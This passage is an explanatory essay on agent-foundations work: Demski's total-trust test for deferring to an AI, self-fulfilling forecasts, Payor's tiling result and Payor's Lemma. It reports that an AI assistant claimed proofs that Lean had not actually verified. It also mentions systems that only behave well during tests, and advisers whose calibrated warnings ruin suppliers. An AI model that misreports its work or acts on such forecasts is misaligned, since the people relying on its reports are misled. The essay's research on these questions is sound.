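In one case, the human inductor could trust the AI without a track record. If the AI ran the human inductor's algorithm on the same evidence, only faster, its estimate today would be the human inductor's estimate at some later date. A human inductor that could prove this would trust the AI as it trusts its own later self. Real AI systems learn differently and from different data, so the case is useful mainly as a starting point.

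### Total trust as a test of the adviser

Demski's approach is to translate the results of Dorst and colleagues into logical induction, so that total trust becomes a test of whether a second inductor is trustworthy. *What comes with cheap math?*, the post that announced the work, doesn't write the test out in symbols, but the self-trust theorem suggests a form for it. Let H be the human inductor and A the AI, and let w now depend on A's later estimate of X. Then H trusts A if

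E_H(X · w) ≳ t · E_H(w)

for every threshold t and every sequence of quantities that a fast program can write down, with E_H standing for H's expectation today.

Suppose H can keep a sure payment of t or exchange it for X. H leaves the decision to A by exchanging the fraction w of the payment, which is all of it when A's estimate is well above t and none of it when the estimate is below t. H then ends up with t + w(X − t). Its expected gain over keeping the payment is E_H(X · w) − t · E_H(w), which the condition makes at least zero in the limit. Under the corresponding "at most" condition, H also expects to do no worse than by always taking X, apart from an error of at most δ. So H values A's judgement in this decision, in the same sense as before, except that small losses may remain on any particular day.

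Total trust depends on what the principal believes, so a gullible principal can totally trust an unreliable agent. Making the principal, H, a logical inductor helps, because H can't go on being wrong about A in any way that a fast program could detect and bet on, at least where the questions eventually get settled. H's trust is then some evidence that A deserves it, which Demski needs if the model is to show when people can *justifiably* trust AI.

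The earlier results that equate deferring to someone's beliefs with delegating decisions to them assume shared values, as Herrmann and colleagues emphasise. Two inductors can satisfy this assumption and still disagree about what is good if each treats the value of an outcome as a quantity to estimate. This approach suits the problem in *Learning Normativity*, where people are unsure of the feedback they give. But the difficulty with sentences that nothing settles then also applies to values, where a person would most like to know whether to defer.

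### Positive and negative results

Demski worked on the project with Anson Berns, who had started coming to his office hours. They tested specific proposals for a trustworthy system against the criterion. Berns looked mainly for negative results and Demski for positive ones.

The announcement describes this division of labour but doesn't state the theorems or name the proposals that passed or failed. Demski released a folder of AI chats, summaries and meeting recordings so that others could join in, and warned readers to interpret it with caution because it probably contained some AI slop. He wanted to understand the results and write them up in his own words before publishing them, and expected a rough draft to take at least a couple more weeks. The project has a clear question and a plausible criterion, but no finished version of the results seems to have been published yet for others to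 assess.

The two developed the mathematics mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, with occasional second opinions from GPT-5.5. Demski asked Claude to verify everything in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. He had not been reading the Lean proofs, or even the formal statements of the theorems. He questioned the AI about whether each formal statement matched the claim in English, and worked through the arguments as he would when reading a mathematics paper. Several times this exposed a big gap between what the AI had claimed and what Lean had verified, and he suspects there are more such gaps.

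The checker does not cause these gaps. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* explains that Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the accompanying statement. That statement may rest on assumptions that nothing can satisfy, from which anything follows. It may also cover less than the mathematician claims, or omit a condition and so claim more than is true of the intended object.

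If the trust condition used a sharp threshold and had to hold for every sentence, no logical inductor would satisfy it, even towards its own later self, because it would fail for the sentence about its own later probability. A theorem that assumed "H trusts A in this sense" could then be correct but vacuous when A is H's later self. One could also correctly prove that no inductor can trust itself in this sense, but that would be an objection to the wording of the condition rather than to the idea behind it.

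Demski couldn't say with confidence that working this way was faster than doing the research by hand. There were many potential results, and he had to judge whether the Lean matched the written explanations, whether the explanations matched his intuitions, and whether the intuitions matched reality. Lean can only check the proofs, not make these judgments for him. It is also easy to get a desired theorem by adding assumptions, and an AI will usually try to do what it is asked. Elaborate mathematics used to be some evidence that its author had thought hard about the model. Demski thinks it is now weaker evidence, which is consistent with his reluctance to publish quickly.

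### What the model leaves out

Demski lists several limits. The agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as in the framework of Dorst and colleagues, and they aren't updateless. Before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, an inductor may fully trust its later estimate of how the coin fell and still want to bind itself to pay. So trust in later beliefs doesn't guarantee tiling in such problems, which the conjectured theorem for updateless agents with limited computation was meant to cover.

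The scheme is also limited to outer alignment, the problem of specifying what an AI system should aim at. It might establish that a certain kind of inductor would deserve deference, but a proof about the inductor would not show whether training had produced such a system or one that only behaves like it during tests.

The model also leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies. This seems the most serious omission for a theory of advice, since people ask for advice to act on it.

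### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose a company buys parts from many small suppliers and pays in advance. It asks an adviser how likely each supplier is to go bankrupt, and cancels its orders with that supplier if the answer is 50 per cent or more. A supplier has a 10 per cent chance of going bankrupt if it keeps the company's orders and a 95 per cent chance if it loses them. Two advisers make the following forecasts.

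| | Forecast of bankruptcy | What the company does | Actual rate of bankruptcy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 95% | cancels | 95% | 0.0475 |
| Second adviser | 10% | keeps ordering | 10% | 0.09 |

Both advisers are perfectly calibrated, and the first has the smaller error. If the company chose by accuracy, it would pick the first, whose warnings ruin its suppliers. Training that rewarded accuracy could favour such forecasts even if the adviser intended no harm, because near-certain outcomes are easier to predict.

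Now suppose that an order earns the company $10,000 if the supplier survives and loses it $50,000 if the supplier goes bankrupt, while cancelling is worth nothing. Keeping the order is worth 0.9 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 50,000 = $4,000 on average. But a company that treats bankruptcy as a fact its decision can't affect will go by the first adviser's record and calculate 0.05 × 10,000 − 0.95 × 50,000 = −$47,000. It will therefore cancel after each warning, believing that this saves $47,000, when it actually gives up an average of $4,000.

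The first adviser's record also passes the test for total trust. When it puts the chance of bankruptcy at 95 per cent or more, bankruptcy follows 95 per cent of the time. Logical induction doesn't exclude the problem either, because no strategy can profit by betting against forecasts that come true at the rate they state. A sentence that is true only if the inductor gives it a probability below ½ pushes the inductor towards a single value, but a sentence that is true only if its probability is at least ½ has two stable values, one near 0 and one near 1. Both satisfy the definition of a logical inductor.

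A performative prediction is a forecast that affects what it forecasts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) discusses such predictions among the objections to its argument that an honest predictor is safe, so the difficulty is not limited to logical inductors.

The company could ask for two forecasts, one for each decision it might make. An honest adviser would answer 10 per cent if the company keeps ordering and 95 per cent if it cancels, and the company would keep ordering. But an adviser that answered 95 per cent to both questions would lead the company to cancel every time, and nobody would find out that its first answer was wrong. The company would have to test that answer by ignoring the warning for a few suppliers chosen at random. It can risk that with small orders, but not with a decision it will make only once.

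## A 2025 tiling result that keeps proof

A proof that a successor is safe needs no track record, unlike trust in a forecaster. James Payor returned to the proof-based approach in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). Payor's program approves a copy of itself by proof, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent could not do.

### Chocolate and successors

The toy problem comes from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), by the pseudonymous researcher cousin_it. Someone asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. X should take the chocolate, and so should every program it accepts, every program that those accept, and so on. The chocolate stands for any property worth preserving. For the payment agent, it could be keeping the approval rule.

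A program can succeed by refusing every successor, but then it can never improve. It can also accept only exact copies of its own source code, but then it rejects a trivially reworded version. Payor wants a program that accepts a broad range of successors.

A program is *good* if every finite chain of accepted successors that starts with it contains only programs that take the chocolate. So a good program takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. Payor's first bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when a formal system T proves good(Y). The bot is assumed to be able to tell whether a proof exists, however long, so that running time isn't part of the problem.

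If T is sound, this bot is good, because every program it accepts is good. But it will not accept a copy of itself.

1. To accept the copy, the bot needs T to prove good(Bot).
2. The bot takes the chocolate, so T only has to prove that the bot accepts good successors and no others. That means proving Prov(good(Y)) → good(Y) for every Y.
3. One possible Y refuses the chocolate, so T can prove that this Y is not good.
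4. By Löb's theorem, T proves the statement in line 2 for this Y only if it also proves good(Y). T would then contradict itself.

One repair makes X accept too many programs instead of too few. Suppose X accepts Y whenever T proves "if X is good, then Y is good". X now accepts itself, but cousin_it points out that it also accepts every program that refuses chocolate. By the definition of "good", if X accepts Y, then X can be good only if Y is. T can therefore prove that if the quoted sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, T then proves the sentence, whatever Y is.

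### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor suspects that the first bot fails because it needs a single proof, of some fixed length, that all future proofs of any length are trustworthy. The repair asks for less. The bot has to prove only that whenever it accepts a new successor, a proof of that successor's safety will exist at the time. Payor defines a new property, written good* here:

good*(X) means that X takes the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, Prov(good*(Y)).

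The definition refers to itself only inside Prov, where the sentence appears as a quotation. Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences. The revised bot, Bot*, takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves good*(Y).

1. To accept a copy of itself, Bot* needs T to prove good*(Bot*).
2. Bot* takes the chocolate, so T only has to prove that Prov(good*(Y)) holds for every Y that Bot* accepts.
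3. Bot* accepts Y exactly when Prov(good*(Y)) holds, so T has to prove Prov(good*(Y)) → Prov(good*(Y)). Löb's theorem blocked the earlier version here, because its right-hand side was good(Y) without the Prov.
4. Both sides are now the same, so the statement is a tautology. T proves it, and Bot* accepts the copy.

Successors appear in the argument only in the phrase "for every Y", so the argument satisfies the Vingean principle. Bot* does not need to determine which programs its copy will accept.

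If T is sound, good* programs keep taking the chocolate. When a good* program X accepts Y, X takes the chocolate and T proves good*(Y). Because T is sound, Y is good* and takes the chocolate too, and the same reasoning applies to whatever Y accepts. But T cannot carry out this argument in general, because it would have to assume its own soundness. Bot* therefore approves its copy without proving that the copy is good in the original sense. Its designers have to supply that last step from outside, much as they did with Weaver's notion of assertibility.

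Payor sketches a proof that the repaired bot, Bot*, accepts every program that the first bot accepted, and the first bot as well. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which is no longer an obstacle. A reader objected that a self-referring definition usually has many solutions, so Bot* might trust exact copies of itself but reject a variant built on another solution. The reader later withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

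### Where the repair stops working

Payor calls the result brittle and gives an example of a harmless program that Bot* rejects. This program accepts Y when T proves that T proves good*(Y). To approve it, T would have to show that

Prov(Prov(good*(Y))) → Prov(good*(Y))

for every Y, including one that refuses chocolate. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that it can prove a falsehood, which a sound system never does. This is the trouble Weaver's machine had when its assistant reported that a proof existed. The repair works only because the extra Prov in the definition happens to match the successor's own search for a proof. Bot* still has no general trust in T. Payor would like a theory that keeps better track of proof lengths, so that nobody has to design such adjustments by hand.

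Payor credits the idea to a comment that a reader called Giles made 13 years earlier, under Benja Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012). Fallenstein had proposed a game in which an opponent presents a program in each round. The player may stop and keep the score so far, or double it and let the program make the next decision. The danger is that some later program will self-destruct. Giles suggested calling a program "quasi-safe" if it does not self-destruct immediately, arithmetic proves that it does not self-destruct after one step, arithmetic proves that arithmetic proves that it does not self-destruct after two steps, and so on. Someone reasoning in a stronger system could then show that quasi-safe programs never self-destruct.

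Fallenstein's own solution adds a symbol K to the formal system, standing for the number of replacements still to come. If K is above zero and the system proves a statement about K, the agent may infer the same statement about K − 1. So if the agent proves that a successor is safe for K replacements, it can trust that successor for K − 1. Since K can stand for any number, the agent can approve its own copy without moving to a weaker system each time. A reader found an error in Fallenstein's first proof, and a revised proof followed.

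In the same discussion, Yudkowsky objected to solutions in which a program recognises copies of itself. The ones he and Herreshoff had tried treated self-modification differently from other actions, so an agent would not extend the same trust to a copy it had built out of transistors. Payor asks whether the new result is a trick of this kind. The result improves on recognising copies, because Bot* accepts programs that work differently from itself, but it still uses a special rule for the question about successors.

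### A guarantee or an expectation

In Fallenstein's game, an agent that maximises expected utility will accept a program with a small chance of self-destructing if the doubled score makes up for the risk, while an agent that requires proof will stop and keep its score. But small risks add up over many generations. If each successor has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a chain of 100 survives only about 37 per cent of the time. A reader of Payor's post suggested shrinking the permitted risk with each generation. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves each time, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however long the chain is. Payor asked in reply why anyone should trust the probabilities. The best answer Payor knew of was a logical inductor, whose guarantees still allow a finite amount of error. The opponent in Fallenstein's game also chooses the programs and may pick a safe-looking one because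 it is unsafe, whereas a proof from a sound system holds no matter who chose the program.

But the proof-based bot needs the successor's source code, and the code must be simple enough to prove things about it in T. The bot's designers must also state exactly what they want to preserve. "Makes no transfer above $10,000 without approval" might be exact enough, but "handles invoices sensibly" would not. An agent that relies on expectation needs grounds for believing that the successor will choose well, but it doesn't need the code or an exact rule. Those grounds come either from near-certainty about the value of the successor's choice, as in the third theorem of *Understanding Trust*, or from total trust in the successor's estimates together with shared goals.

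The two approaches also address different questions. Payor uses "tiling" for a program's ability to prove itself safe to run. Bot* has no utility function, so it has no motive either to change itself or to leave itself alone. Refusing every successor would have met the original requirement. If Bot*'s test were added to the payment agent, the agent would consider only new versions that provably keep the approval rule and pick the one with the highest expected utility. This would cover the deletion of the whole rule, which the third theorem does not. But if the agent could edit the test and expected to gain by removing it, the original problem would return.

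### Keeping the learning algorithm fixed

One reader of *Seeking Collaborators* proposed a fixed top level, a learning algorithm that never changes. The reader thought it might be easier to prove, or at least argue persuasively, that such a system ends up with some desirable property. The reader counted current deep learning as an example because the training procedure does not rewrite itself, even though nobody knows what algorithm a trained network runs.

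Besides raising the problem of inner agents, Demski replied that proving what the system eventually converges to would not help much, because any interesting learning system would take too long to converge. The reader answered that a good guarantee would have to show that any inner agents were too limited to improve themselves.

With that answer, the proposal remains viable but loses much of its simplicity, because the guarantee must now cover whatever arises below the fixed level. A test like Payor's would not provide that guarantee, because Bot* examines programs that someone presents to it as successors, and no one would present an agent that emerges during training.

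### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

Payor is also the source of a lemma that Demski hopes will replace Löb's theorem in reasoning about cooperation. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues used Löb's theorem for this purpose in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Suppose the two firms' payment agents can read each other's code, and each shares its list of fraudulent suppliers if it can prove that the other will share. Let x be "both agents share". A proof of x would make both agents share, so T proves Prov(x) → x. By Löb's theorem, T then proves x, and both share. The usual proof of the theorem relies on a self-referring sentence, which *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) paraphrases as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate".

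Payor found this unsatisfying as a model of choice. Agents should cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it, whereas here the proof seems to bring itself about. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, uses Payor's alternative, in which each agent shares if T proves that a proof of x would be enough to make x true. Payor's Lemma states:

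if T proves Prov(Prov(x) → x) → x, then T proves x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), also by Critch, calls a group trustworthy if a proof that it will cooperate would be enough to make it cooperate. The lemma, which has a six-line proof, then implies that a group will cooperate if verifying its own trustworthiness would be enough to make it cooperate.

1. If x is true, then Prov(x) → x is true as well, since its conclusion holds.
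2. T proves line 1, so if T proves x, it also proves Prov(x) → x.
3. By the agents' rule, if T proves Prov(x) → x, then x is true.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give Prov(x) → x.
5. T has now proved line 4, so Prov(Prov(x) → x) holds.
6. Lines 3 and 5 give x.

Critch estimates that a proof using Löb's theorem takes about 18 lines. Payor's proof requires neither a self-referring sentence nor the assumption that whenever T proves a statement, T also proves that it proves that statement.

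A reader worried that these agents would also cooperate if they proved that no argument for cooperation existed, which seems self-destructive. Payor answered that they can never prove that no such argument exists. If the other firm's agent always withholds its list, then x is false, and proving Prov(x) → x would amount to proving that T is consistent, which T cannot do. The payment agent therefore withholds too.

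### Replacing proof with probability

In *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (2025), Demski calls Prov(x) "belief", Prov(x) → x "reliability", and a proof of reliability "trust". By Löb's theorem, trusting a belief is equivalent to having it. This equivalence cannot carry over to probabilities, because an agent can be confident that its estimate of x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem is also fragile, because it can depend on whether one of the two agents uses ordinary arithmetic or arithmetic plus the principle that whatever arithmetic proves is true, even if both agents consider the two systems almost certainly sound.

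Payor's Lemma looks more robust. Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) replaces "T proves x" with "x has probability above p". Under this change, conclusions usually become less certain with each step of reasoning. For example, if x and "if x, then y" each have probability above 0.9, y is guaranteed only a probability above 0.8. Line 2 of the proof avoids this loss because it starts from a tautology, which has probability 1. The proof needs only two rules about probability: theorems have probability 1, and if T proves that a implies b, then b is at least as probable as a.

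Demski could not show that these rules remain consistent with the other laws of probability once sentences can refer to their own probabilities. Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to derive the rules from Christiano's theory of self-describing probabilities, assuming that only theorems have probability 1. Demski replied that the assumption is false. In Christiano's theory, the sentence "this sentence has probability less than 1" must have probability 1, yet it is neither true nor provable. Kumar later called the post's framing confused but stood by some of its core intuitions. A LessWrong reference page, *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic version as a possibility.

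Even a sound probabilistic lemma would not give an agent a general way to choose actions. Critch's rule works for a known game in which someone has already defined "cooperate", and Demski has not found a way to turn it into a procedure for choosing among arbitrary actions. Such a procedure would also need a criterion for which outcomes to bring about, because, as a reader of Demski's comparison pointed out, Prov(x) → x is desirable only when x is. An agent that acts to make x true because it believes x will happen may be keeping its side of a bargain, or it may be cancelling orders from a healthy supplier because someone predicted that the supplier would go bankrupt.
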